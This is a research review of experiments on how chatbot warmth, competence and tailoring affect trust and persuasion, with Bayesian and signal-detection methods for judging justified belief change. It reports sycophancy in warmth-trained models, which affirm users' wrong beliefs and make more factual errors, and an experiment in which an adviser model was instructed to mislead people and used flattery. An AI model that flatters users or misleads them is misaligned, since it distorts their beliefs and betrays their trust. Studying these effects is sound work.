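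Competence raised trust far more than warmth did. Warmth raised trust in a capable chatbot about as much as in an incapable one, and the two traits did not significantly interact (p = .900).

The published standard errors imply that the experiment could reliably detect an interaction of about 1 point on the seven-point scale, comparing the extremes of both features. The whole effect of warmth, from minimal to maximal, was only 0.6 points. The experiment would therefore have had a fair chance of missing an interaction in which warmth added nothing to trust in an incompetent chatbot and a full point to trust in a competent one. The very high p-value makes such an interaction less likely, because it implies that the estimate was within about 0.4 points of zero and that the 95% interval extended to at most about 1 point either way.

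The lowest level of competence also accounted for most of the difference in trust, which rose by 1.97 points between minimal and medium competence but by only 0.34 between medium and maximal. The upper half of the scale is the better guide for a developer who is thinking of calling an ordinary assistant a specialist, because an ordinary assistant hasn't been instructed to be incompetent. In that half, neither feature had much effect on trust.

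The instructions also partly overlap with the outcome, because the prompt that set the chatbot's warmth defined it as friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity. A chatbot that follows this prompt may behave more honestly as well as more nicely, for example by admitting what it doesn't know. The 0.6 points might therefore overstate the effect of friendliness alone on trust.

Kadambi and colleagues found no significant effect of competence on human-likeness, and no significant interaction between competence and warmth (p = .154). These results give little support to their claims that the most human-like chatbots were those that seemed "both capable and kind", and that friendliness without competence made a chatbot seem less human.

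The experiment also offers a weak test of the prediction that warmth matters more for personal advice than for factual questions. The researchers assigned each person one topic, either factual (biology or American history) or personal (healthy living or relationships). People who discussed personal topics found the chatbot warmer (4.37 against 3.80) and more human-like (4.09 against 3.32), but didn't trust it significantly more. Kadambi and colleagues write in the abstract that personal topics "amplified" the effects of warmth and competence, but the comparisons they report in detail show only that some ratings were higher for personal topics overall. The prediction would be supported if warmth raised trust more on personal topics than on factual ones. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to provide much evidence about that.

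### Warmth combined with personal tailoring

The Harborview flood-barrier experiment has the right outcome and a current model, GPT-5.4, but the wrong second feature. Yazan and colleagues found these average falls in people's confidence in the experts, in points out of 100:

| | Not tailored | Tailored to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| **Warm tone** | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The interaction was +11.7 points (95% interval 2.3 to 21.1) after adjusting for differences between participants. This is the only clear interaction in these experiments. It is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so if it is real, 11.7 is probably an overestimate.

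In this table, warmth appears to work better when the assistant also tailors its explanations, but tailoring is different from expertise. The tailored assistant opened with a line such as "Let me explain it based on your background in nursing" and then used analogies from nursing. This shows the nurse that the assistant knows something about her, but gives her no reason to think that it knows about flood barriers.

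The ratings support this. For honesty, lack of bias and integrity, the plain assistant scored 5.09 out of 7 and the neutral, tailored one scored 4.80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tailoring also made the neutral assistant seem warmer, raising its warmth rating from 4.24 to 4.73. In this experiment, tailoring was therefore more like added friendliness than a credential.

To explain why two friendly cues each did harm alone but not together, Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references clash with a neutral tone and suit a warm one. An assistant with a neutral tone may seem odd or even intrusive when it brings up your hobbies. The researchers also consider whether the analogies diluted the argument by adding 21 words unrelated to the budget, but the warm assistant's tailored answers grew by the same amount without becoming less persuasive. If the clash explains the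 result, the finding is about consistency of style, and it would apply to expertise only if a specialist label also clashed with one of the tones. A "flood-risk specialist" label might well clash with emojis, and then the interaction between warmth and expertise would be negative.

#### Two kinds of trust

Yazan and colleagues also asked people about their "competent trust" and "emotional trust" in the assistant. Each additional point of competent trust went with a move 3.5 points further from the experts, and each additional point of emotional trust went with a move 2.9 points smaller. This might suggest that an assistant is more persuasive when it seems competent and less persuasive when it makes people feel comfortable.

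Despite its name, the competent trust scale measures trustworthiness rather than expertise, because its questions are about honesty, bias and integrity, and none is about whether the assistant is knowledgeable or skilled. The emotional trust scale measures how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant for their decision. This suggests that the people who moved furthest thought the assistant was honest but didn't feel especially comfortable depending on it.

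The opposite signs may also be partly a statistical artifact. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of about 0.77, and a model that includes two such similar ratings can easily estimate a positive effect for one and a negative effect for the other. Someone who scored a point higher on both would have moved only about half a point further. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the decision, and neither the warm tone nor the tailoring changed either kind significantly. The opposite signs therefore can't explain why the warm assistant was less persuasive.

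The four versions had similar effects on decisions, with 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget switching to rejection. Participants had no personal stake in the decision because the city was imaginary, and a 7-point shift in confidence may be too small to change many yes-or-no answers.

### Donations, purchases and moral dilemmas

Other experiments measure what people do or intend to do after talking to a chatbot with a particular manner. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

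Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions, and none of the interactions was significant. Pessimistic fundraisers raised slightly more than optimistic ones (p = .05), even though people found the pessimistic ones less competent and less trustworthy. Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimism put people in a bad mood and that people donated to feel better.

This experiment is a poor test of whether warmth and expertise combine. The authoritative manner was the closest thing to a credential, but it didn't make the fundraiser seem more competent. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% could tell whether the fundraiser was meant to be authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter could when it was both optimistic and submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. The rational manner raised perceived competence by 0.36 points, but it used statistics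 where the emotional manner used personal stories, so the argument changed as well as the speaker.

One result is consistent with the idea that a friendly manner makes ability more reassuring. People saw the least risk in trusting a fundraiser that was optimistic and rational, and the most in trusting one that was pessimistic and rational (p = .03 for the interaction). But this was one of many tests, the effect was small, and donations did not show the same pattern.

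Genç and colleagues planned the sample to detect medium-sized differences among the eight versions. For a single interaction between two features, 360 people are enough to detect an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The researchers argue that the results weren't significant because the manipulations were weak, not because the experiment lacked power. Both explanations are likely, since weak manipulations produce small effects, which the experiment couldn't detect.

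People who rated the fundraiser as more competent gave more, by €0.92 per point, and the association with trust was similar. These are only correlations, like the 30% figure from Rel-A.I. Making the fundraiser pessimistic lowered perceived competence but not donations.

#### Warmth or competence, but never both

Earlier chatbot research mostly came from marketing and compared warmth with competence instead of combining them. In *Can Chatbots Be Persuasive?* (2023), Schwede, Meyer and colleagues showed 288 German speakers a screenshot of a scripted chat in which a shopping assistant recommended headphones. The assistant was warm, competent or neutral, and in half of the versions it admitted a minor drawback of the product.

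When the assistant admitted the drawback, both the warm and the competent styles helped. People found the warm assistant itself more persuasive than the neutral one (5.37 against 3.68 out of 7), and they found the competent assistant's message more persuasive than the neutral one's (5.69 against 4.37). People who gave higher ratings of either kind also tended to have a stronger intention to buy. Admitting the drawback did not help the neutral assistant.

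Schwede and colleagues did not test a chatbot with both styles, so their results don't show whether it would have the benefits of each. They say the two styles might just as well weaken each other. The participants also only read someone else's chat with a scripted chatbot, so the results may not apply well to a conversation with a current assistant.

A more recent experiment has the same gap. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao. They had 447 people in China chat with an AI about stress for about six minutes. The AI was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or competent, meaning formal and logical. It then gave its view on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to help more people or refusing to cause harm.

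When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In life-or-death cases, they saw the competent one as more capable of moral judgment and concern, especially when it accepted the trade-off. The experiment measured people's impressions of the chatbot, not whether they adopted its moral view. Because the competent chatbot was not warm, the experiment also can't show whether a chatbot with both traits would have done best in both situations.

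It does complicate the earlier prediction about stakes. The placebo studies suggested that people who depend on an adviser want goodwill as well as skill, but here higher stakes made the cooler manner look better. One difference is that the patients were worried about their own health, while these participants were judging a decision about strangers. Someone who asks an assistant about their own test results may be more like the patients.

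### What these experiments rule out

| Experiment | What it varied | People | Outcome | Interaction found | Interaction it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Expert or AI label; human-like or neutral tone | 955 | Belief, 0 to 100 | Not significant; within about 2.8 points of zero | About 7 points |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Three levels of warmth; three of competence | 58, each using all nine versions | Trust, seven-point scale | Not significant; within about 0.4 points of zero | About 1 point |
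| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral tone; tailored or not | 407 | Confidence in experts, 0 to 100 | +11.7 points | About 13 points |
| Genç and colleagues | Optimism, authority and style of reasoning | 360 | Donation, €0 to €10 | None significant | About 0.6 standard deviations |
| Schwede and colleagues | Warm, competent or neutral style | 288 | Intention to buy | No version with both | – |
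| Zhang and Zhao, as described by Dolan | Warm or competent style | 447 | Trust and moral impressions | No version with both | – |

The results make a very large interaction unlikely, at least in the settings the researchers tested. If an expert label and a human-like tone together changed beliefs by 8 points more than their separate effects predict, Boissin and colleagues would probably have detected it. An interaction of that size would have been most of the 10-point fall in conspiracy beliefs. The trust results also count against an interaction of much more than 1 point out of 7.

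The existing results don't rule out the interactions that a developer might plausibly see. The results on belief are compatible with both the +3 and the −2 of the running example. If beliefs vary as much as they did in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, detecting an interaction of +3 would take about 4,900 people, five times as many as they had. Pooling the existing experiments wouldn't solve this problem, because optimism, emojis and a human-like tone are different treatments, and donations and trust ratings don't measure beliefs.

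The evidence against a large benefit from a friendlier tone alone is a little stronger. Boissin and colleagues' results put the average effect of a human-like tone within about 4 points of zero. In the Harborview experiment, averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, the warm tone changed persuasion by −1.9 points (95% interval −6.5 to 2.8). That makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely there, but it doesn't rule out the 2-point gain in the running example.

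Boissin and colleagues' participants held a definite belief and received evidence aimed directly at it. Research on human speakers predicts that the source should matter little under those conditions. The Harborview participants, by contrast, knew nothing about the city, and the assistant gave them opinions without any factual claims. There, the warm tone did have an effect, but a negative one. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm a pattern, but their results fit the earlier prediction that an assistant's persona matters most when the topic is unfamiliar and the answer gives people little to judge. None of these experiments tested a specialist label under those conditions.

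## Working out how much belief change accuracy justifies

When a friendlier assistant changes people's beliefs more, it may be misleading them, or it may be bringing them closer to the truth because they trusted it too little before. To tell which, a researcher has to quantify how much belief change the assistant's accuracy justifies.

### How far to move on a single answer

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 40% chance that her landlord must return her deposit within 30 days. An assistant that is right about such questions 80% of the time tells her that he must. Out of 100 claims that seem as likely to her as this one, about 40 are true, and the assistant confirms 32 of them. The other 60 are false, and it wrongly confirms 12. So 32 of the 44 claims it confirms are true, and she should now be about 73% confident.

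Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting belief (p) and any accuracy (r):

justified belief = r × p / [r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)]

The justified belief change is therefore 33 points. If her belief rises to 85%, the excess is 12 points. If it rises only to 60%, she has moved 13 points too little.

| Accuracy of the assistant | Justified belief, starting from 40% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
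| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 86% |

If making an assistant friendlier lowered its accuracy from 80% to 70%, the justified belief would fall by 12 points. A friendly version that was as persuasive as the plain one would be too persuasive, even though a comparison of belief change alone would show no difference.

The justified change also depends on the starting belief. With an 80% accurate assistant, someone who starts at 10% should move up 21 percentage points, while someone who starts at 90% should move up only 7. A researcher should therefore calculate the justified change for each participant and average the results.

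### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the assistant is equally accurate on true and false claims, but an assistant that tends to agree with its users is less accurate on false ones. It might confirm 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On the tenant's 100 claims it would still be right 80 times, but it would confirm 18 false claims along with 38 true ones, so its "yes" would justify only 68% confidence. Its "no" would be stronger evidence than the even-handed assistant's, because it so rarely rejects a true claim. After a "no", her confidence should fall to 5%, compared with 14% for the even-handed assistant.

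An assistant that repeats a claim doesn't add new evidence. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models sources whose reports don't influence one another. If two such sources are each right 80% of the time and agree, they justify 91% confidence. One assistant making the same claim twice still justifies about 73%.

Users also rarely know how accurate an assistant is. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a model by the philosopher Erik J. Olsson in which the listener uses the accuracy she expects. If she thinks 70% and 90% are equally likely, she uses 80%. She also revises that estimate according to how plausible the assistant's claims seem. If the assistant says something is true that she thought only 10% likely, her estimate should drop from 80% to about 77%. This lets people notice a bad source without knowing the right answers,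 but it also makes someone with firm false beliefs lower their estimate of an accurate assistant.

### When the assistant gives reasons

So far the assistant has only said whether a claim is true. If it also points the tenant to a clause in her contract that confirms the claim, and she reads the clause, she can reasonably become almost certain, however unreliable the assistant usually is, so a large belief change isn't excessive. Reasons she can't check are just more claims from the assistant.

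Finding an assistant's case convincing is good evidence for its answer only if the assistant couldn't have made an equally convincing case for the opposite answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had a language model argue for right or wrong answers to questions on subjects such as physics and probability. In people's first conversations, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if its answer was right and 57% if it was wrong. On those figures, someone who gave the model's answer a 40% chance beforehand and then found its case convincing should raise that estimate only to about 50%.

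Those were questions that people had felt sure about. On the questions they were least sure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right (76%) than when it was wrong (82%), and the difference could be chance. Being persuaded on these questions was therefore no evidence that the model was right, so it didn't justify any change in belief.

### Comparing right and wrong answers

A second method doesn't require measuring what people believed beforehand. The researcher makes the assistant right on some questions and wrong on others, then counts how often people accept the right answers and how often they accept the wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that measuring agreement alone isn't enough, because someone who accepts every answer also accepts the right ones.

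Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Neutral assistant | Friendly assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 80% | 88% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 40% | 52% |
| **Discrimination (d′)** | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| **Criterion (c)** | −0.29 | −0.61 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose each answer feels plausible to the user to some degree, and these feelings form one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers. The curves overlap, but right answers feel more plausible on average. The user accepts any answer that feels more plausible than some threshold.

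Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The user leans towards accepting answers if c is negative and towards rejecting them if it is positive.

d′ = z(right accepted) − z(wrong accepted)

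c = −½ × [z(right accepted) + z(wrong accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 40% becomes −0.253. For the neutral assistant, d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and c is −½ × (0.842 − 0.253), or −0.29.

People accept more of the friendly assistant's answers, both right and wrong, but they are about as good as before at telling the two apart. Their judgement looks worse in the raw percentages because the gap between right and wrong answers accepted shrinks from 40 points to 36.

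#### Whether a lower threshold does harm

Accepting more of an assistant's answers is useful if the assistant is usually right. In the example, friendliness makes people accept right answers more often by 8 percentage points and wrong answers more often by 12. If 80 of every 100 answers are right, people accept about 6 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. The extra right answers outnumber the extra wrong ones whenever the assistant's accuracy is above 60%.

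The stakes change this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the best criterion is:

best c = ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right one)] / d′

If the assistant is right 80% of the time and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is −1.26. Users of both assistants are then too cautious, and the friendly tone helps by making them more trusting. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad, as it might be for a question about drug doses, the best criterion is +0.20. Both groups are then too trusting, and the friendly tone moves users further from the best criterion.

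### What a friendly tone does to acceptance

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. Their 199 participants could search the web while answering six factual questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was wrong on three of them. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, with odds ratios of 2.05 when it was wrong (p = .030) and 1.93 when it was right (p = .057). Tone did not significantly affect how many questions people got right.

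Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, which was statistically significant, but the effect on right answers is almost the same size. For the neutral assistant in the example, these effects would raise acceptance from 80% to 89% of right answers and from 40% to 58% of wrong ones, which is close to a pure change of threshold. However, the estimates are imprecise, and they adjust for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its tone may have influenced these ratings.

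Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found the opposite. They gave 120 students a 30-question quiz with help from a polite or a neutral chatbot that was wrong on nine questions. If the published rates are shares of all 30 questions, as they appear to be, students accepted 91% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, compared with 89% and 67% for the polite chatbot. Politeness made students more cautious and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

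This politeness wasn't very warm, though. It consisted of phrases such as "With respect" in an encyclopedia-style paragraph, and students found the polite version more mentally demanding, which may mean that they read it more carefully. In the one wrong answer that Pak and colleagues print in full, the polite version also ends by suggesting "polite further inquiry", which almost hints that something is wrong. Unlike emojis, a stiff tone may protect readers by slowing them down.

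### How well people tell right advice from wrong

Other recent experiments didn't vary warmth, but they show how much good or harm a friendly tone could do. The last two columns below apply the formulas above to the published percentages.

| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, when people chose to consult the AI | 93% | 80% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
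| Reasoning questions, first conversation, AI disagrees | 84% | 57% | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Physicians, AI disagrees | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Ten older datasets, AI disagrees | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |

The first row comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), who gave 359 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. People working alone got 46% right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71% right on puzzles where it was set to give the correct answer and 32% where it was set to give the tempting wrong one. People with access to the chatbot were about 12 points more confident than people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

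The second row is from Jones and colleagues, and the third is from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The third study also has data on one sign of expertise, the AI's cited sources. When physicians judged that at least one source supported the AI's answer, they adopted 77% of right advice instead of 34%, but also 65% of wrong advice instead of 8%. Their threshold for accepting advice was much lower in these cases, and their discrimination between right and wrong advice was, if anything, worse. But physicians decided for themselves which answers had support, so an answer they already found convincing may have made its sources look better.

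The bottom row comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed over 41,000 decisions about topics such as skin cancer and fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, but people who had already reached a different answer mostly kept it.

These rows aren't directly comparable. People who choose to consult a chatbot probably want its answer, while people who have just committed to their own answer have a reason to defend it. Much of the advice in the ten datasets was also just a label or a probability, without a conversation. Discrimination is modest in every row, but the criterion varies from very lenient to fairly strict.

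Explanations can help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, but not reliably. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, on law school admission questions, people agreed with right answers most often (89%) and corrected wrong ones most often (48%) when they saw explanations written by a language model. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers using such explanations relied on them too much and became less accurate.

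#### What models know and what users think they know

A model often has internal signs that an answer is doubtful, but the user can't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, then compared those estimates with the probabilities the model assigned. They scored both by how often a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, and people's estimates scored 59% to 60%.

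Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, so they again changed people's threshold for trusting an answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models still typically score 70% to 85% on factual questions.

The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues counted only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's own confidence ("I am not sure" when it was low, "I am sure" when it was high). Wording that varies with the model's confidence can therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

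#### Excess belief change without foolish listeners

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. After four conversations, people who saw the correct answer each time accepted the next piece of advice 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. People who didn't see the correct answers accepted it 90% and 89% of the time, respectively.

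Judged by accuracy alone, people should not move towards the answers of an adviser that is always wrong. But people who received no feedback had little evidence of how accurate their adviser was. Jones and colleagues had every adviser agree with two of each person's four confident answers and disagree with the other two, so comparing an adviser's answers with those four could not distinguish the best adviser from the worst.

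Even with feedback, some continuing trust was defensible. A person might start out as confident as if she had already seen the assistant answer eight out of ten questions correctly. After four straight errors, she would still expect it to be right 8 times out of 14, or 57% of the time. Excess belief change therefore doesn't by itself show that people reasoned badly.

### Opinions with no correct answer

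Neither method works directly on a question such as whether a city should build more housing, because there is no answer key. A researcher can still check the factual claims the assistant makes, but a conversation full of accurate facts can be one-sided.

Researchers can partly test whether belief change is justified by having the assistant argue for more housing with some people and against it with others. The arguments are equally good on both sides, and within each side only the tone varies. Suppose the warm version moves people 2 points further toward whichever side it argues. Those extra points can't reflect the truth about housing, since the same tone added them to both sides. This result would show that warmth changed beliefs more than the arguments justified, but not how much of the remaining change was reasonable.

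The same point applies to many of the persuasion experiments in earlier sections. Researchers chose which side the AI argued, so its position was not evidence for that side. Only the content of its arguments could justify a change in belief.

### People who trust AI too little

For people like those in the ten datasets, a friendlier tone might help. Suppose the tenant moves from 40% to only 60% after hearing from the plain assistant, but to 65% after hearing from the friendly one. The extra 5 points are an improvement because they bring her closer to the justified 73%.

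However, if warmth only lowers the threshold, it also makes her more likely to accept the answers she was right to doubt. Warmth also affects people who need no encouragement. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants checked a non-AI website for every question and 63 never did. An average excess of zero could mean everyone trusts the assistant about the right amount, or that half trust it far too much and half far too little. Researchers should therefore report how many people moved too far and how many too little, as well as the average.

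### Whether warmth is evidence of good intent

The reasoning so far assumes that tone is irrelevant to whether an answer is true. One could object that warmth is legitimate evidence of truth. Friendly people are somewhat more likely to mean well, and people who mean well are less likely to mislead, so a listener who gives a warm adviser more weight may be reasoning correctly.

A human adviser's warmth can justify a larger change in belief. Suppose half of all advisers mean well and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are selfish and are right 60% of the time. An adviser picked at random is right 75% of the time. If that adviser endorses a claim that a listener thinks is 40% likely to be true, the listener is justified in raising that to 67%. Now suppose that 80% of the well-meaning advisers are warm, but only 40% of the selfish ones are. Two thirds of warm advisers then mean well,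 and warm advisers are right 80% of the time on average. Their endorsement justifies raising the listener's belief to 73%, which is 6 points more than for an adviser picked at random.

The gain requires warmth to be more common among reliable advisers than unreliable ones. If developers make every assistant warm, whether or not it is accurate, a warm tone leaves the estimate at 75%. If training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found, a warm tone should lower the listener's confidence. Warmth could still be a sign of accuracy if companies that take care over tone also take care over accuracy, but a company may equally add warmth to keep people using the product. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of many released assistants with how warm users find them.

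*The Decision to Verify* assigned tone at random and had the model rewrite right and wrong answers in the same warm style, so warmth carried no information about correctness. The extra agreement was therefore unjustified, although participants may have been applying a habit that works with people. A lower threshold for every answer is what one would expect from someone who takes warmth as a sign of a better source.

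People also seem poor at judging an AI's intentions from conversation. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adviser that was always wrong had been instructed to mislead people. Participants who had seen the correct answers thought it about as likely that the adviser had made mistakes as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and a model instructed to mislead can flatter as easily as an honest one.

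Even if warm assistants were more accurate on average, the tenant couldn't use a tone that never varies to decide which answers to doubt.

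## Measuring what friendliness training does to accuracy and agreement

How much the tenant should believe her assistant depends on how often it is right. Training it on warm replies may lead it to make more factual mistakes and to agree more often with whatever she already thinks.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

The main evidence on accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, covering factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other common uses. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts or meaning. They then trained GPT-4o and four openly available models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b) on the rewritten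 replies.

Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions from four sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA common misconceptions, and Disinfo conspiracy theories. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. They used 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. On a sample, its marks matched one human rater's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

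| Question set | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the set. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

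Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. When the user sounded sad ("Nothing seems to be going right"), the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.2. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. In another test, the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' in this test.

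### Where the "10 to 30 points" comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract that errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their main average is 7.43 points. They don't define the range, but a breakdown by model in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, suggests where it comes from. The table shows how many more errors each warm model made than its original, averaged over the four question sets.

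| Model | Question alone | Sad user | Wrong belief | Sad user with wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The preprint covers 90 combinations of model and situation. The gap reached 10 points in only about a third of them, and nearly all of those involved Qwen or Mistral. The range in the abstract therefore seems to describe the worse cases. For GPT-4o, the only commercial model, the largest published gap was 8.1 points.

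In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Readers could easily mistake this for a typical result. On ordinary questions, accuracy fell 7.43 points from about 81%, a relative loss of about 9%.

The breakdown also shows that a sad remark widened the gap for both Llama models and for Qwen, but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral. A developer therefore can't use the average of 11.9 points to predict how sadness will affect a particular model.

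Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief. Averaged over all the situations in the preprint, the original models answered about 24% of questions wrongly when the user stated a wrong belief, and the warm models about 35%, an increase of roughly 43%. But the warm models' errors also rose by about 37% when the user stated no belief. Most of the reported increase is therefore a general loss of accuracy. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap in error rates was likewise 7.6 percentage points without a stated belief and 11.0 with one, so only about 3.4 points reflect extra agreement.

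Some of the mistakes were unrelated to pleasing the user. For example, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war without US involvement had the most casualties. It named the Second World War and added in the same reply that the United States had played a significant role in it.

### Did warmth cause the errors?

Retraining a model can damage it in ways unrelated to the style of the new replies. Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks for this.

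The researchers first tested general ability with a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge (MMLU) and a set of school maths problems (GSM8K). The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. They apparently still had most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

Reply length explained little of the effect of warmth training. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

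The most informative check was to train three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

This is good but incomplete evidence that the style of the replies mattered. Cold replies are also more concise and direct, which may help a model answer factual questions regardless of its warmth. The researchers trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because cold training was unstable, and the lower rate may have done less damage to the model. They didn't train a cold version of Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on ordinary questions.

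Refusals may also have slightly affected the medical results for the two Llama models. The original versions declined about 5% of the questions, and the warm versions declined almost none. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates, so the warm versions were scored on questions the originals had avoided. If those questions were unusually hard, they could account for a few points of the gap in error rates.

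#### Instructions instead of training

Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. The losses in accuracy were generally smaller and less consistent than with training. According to the preprint, Qwen-32b became 4.1 points less accurate on ordinary questions and 9.3 points less accurate when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama-70b became 4.4 points more accurate on ordinary questions and barely changed when the user stated a wrong belief.

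*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), a later study, also found mixed effects. Similar instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. They raised Llama-8b's score on maths problems from 39% to 65% but lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long instructions may have helped the small model work through the maths. A developer therefore can't assume that a warm prompt is harmless, or that it will affect two models in the same way.

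#### The case against warmth as the cause

Shi and colleagues' main objection is that Ibrahim and colleagues needed another comparison model, retrained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. If that model also became less accurate, the cause would be the retraining rather than the warmth.

This comparison used three small models and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. The table shows the average change in accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, calculated from the published scores.

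| Model | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

On average, training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the tests, which are mostly single questions. The replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, so a newer model may have learned worse behavior from them.

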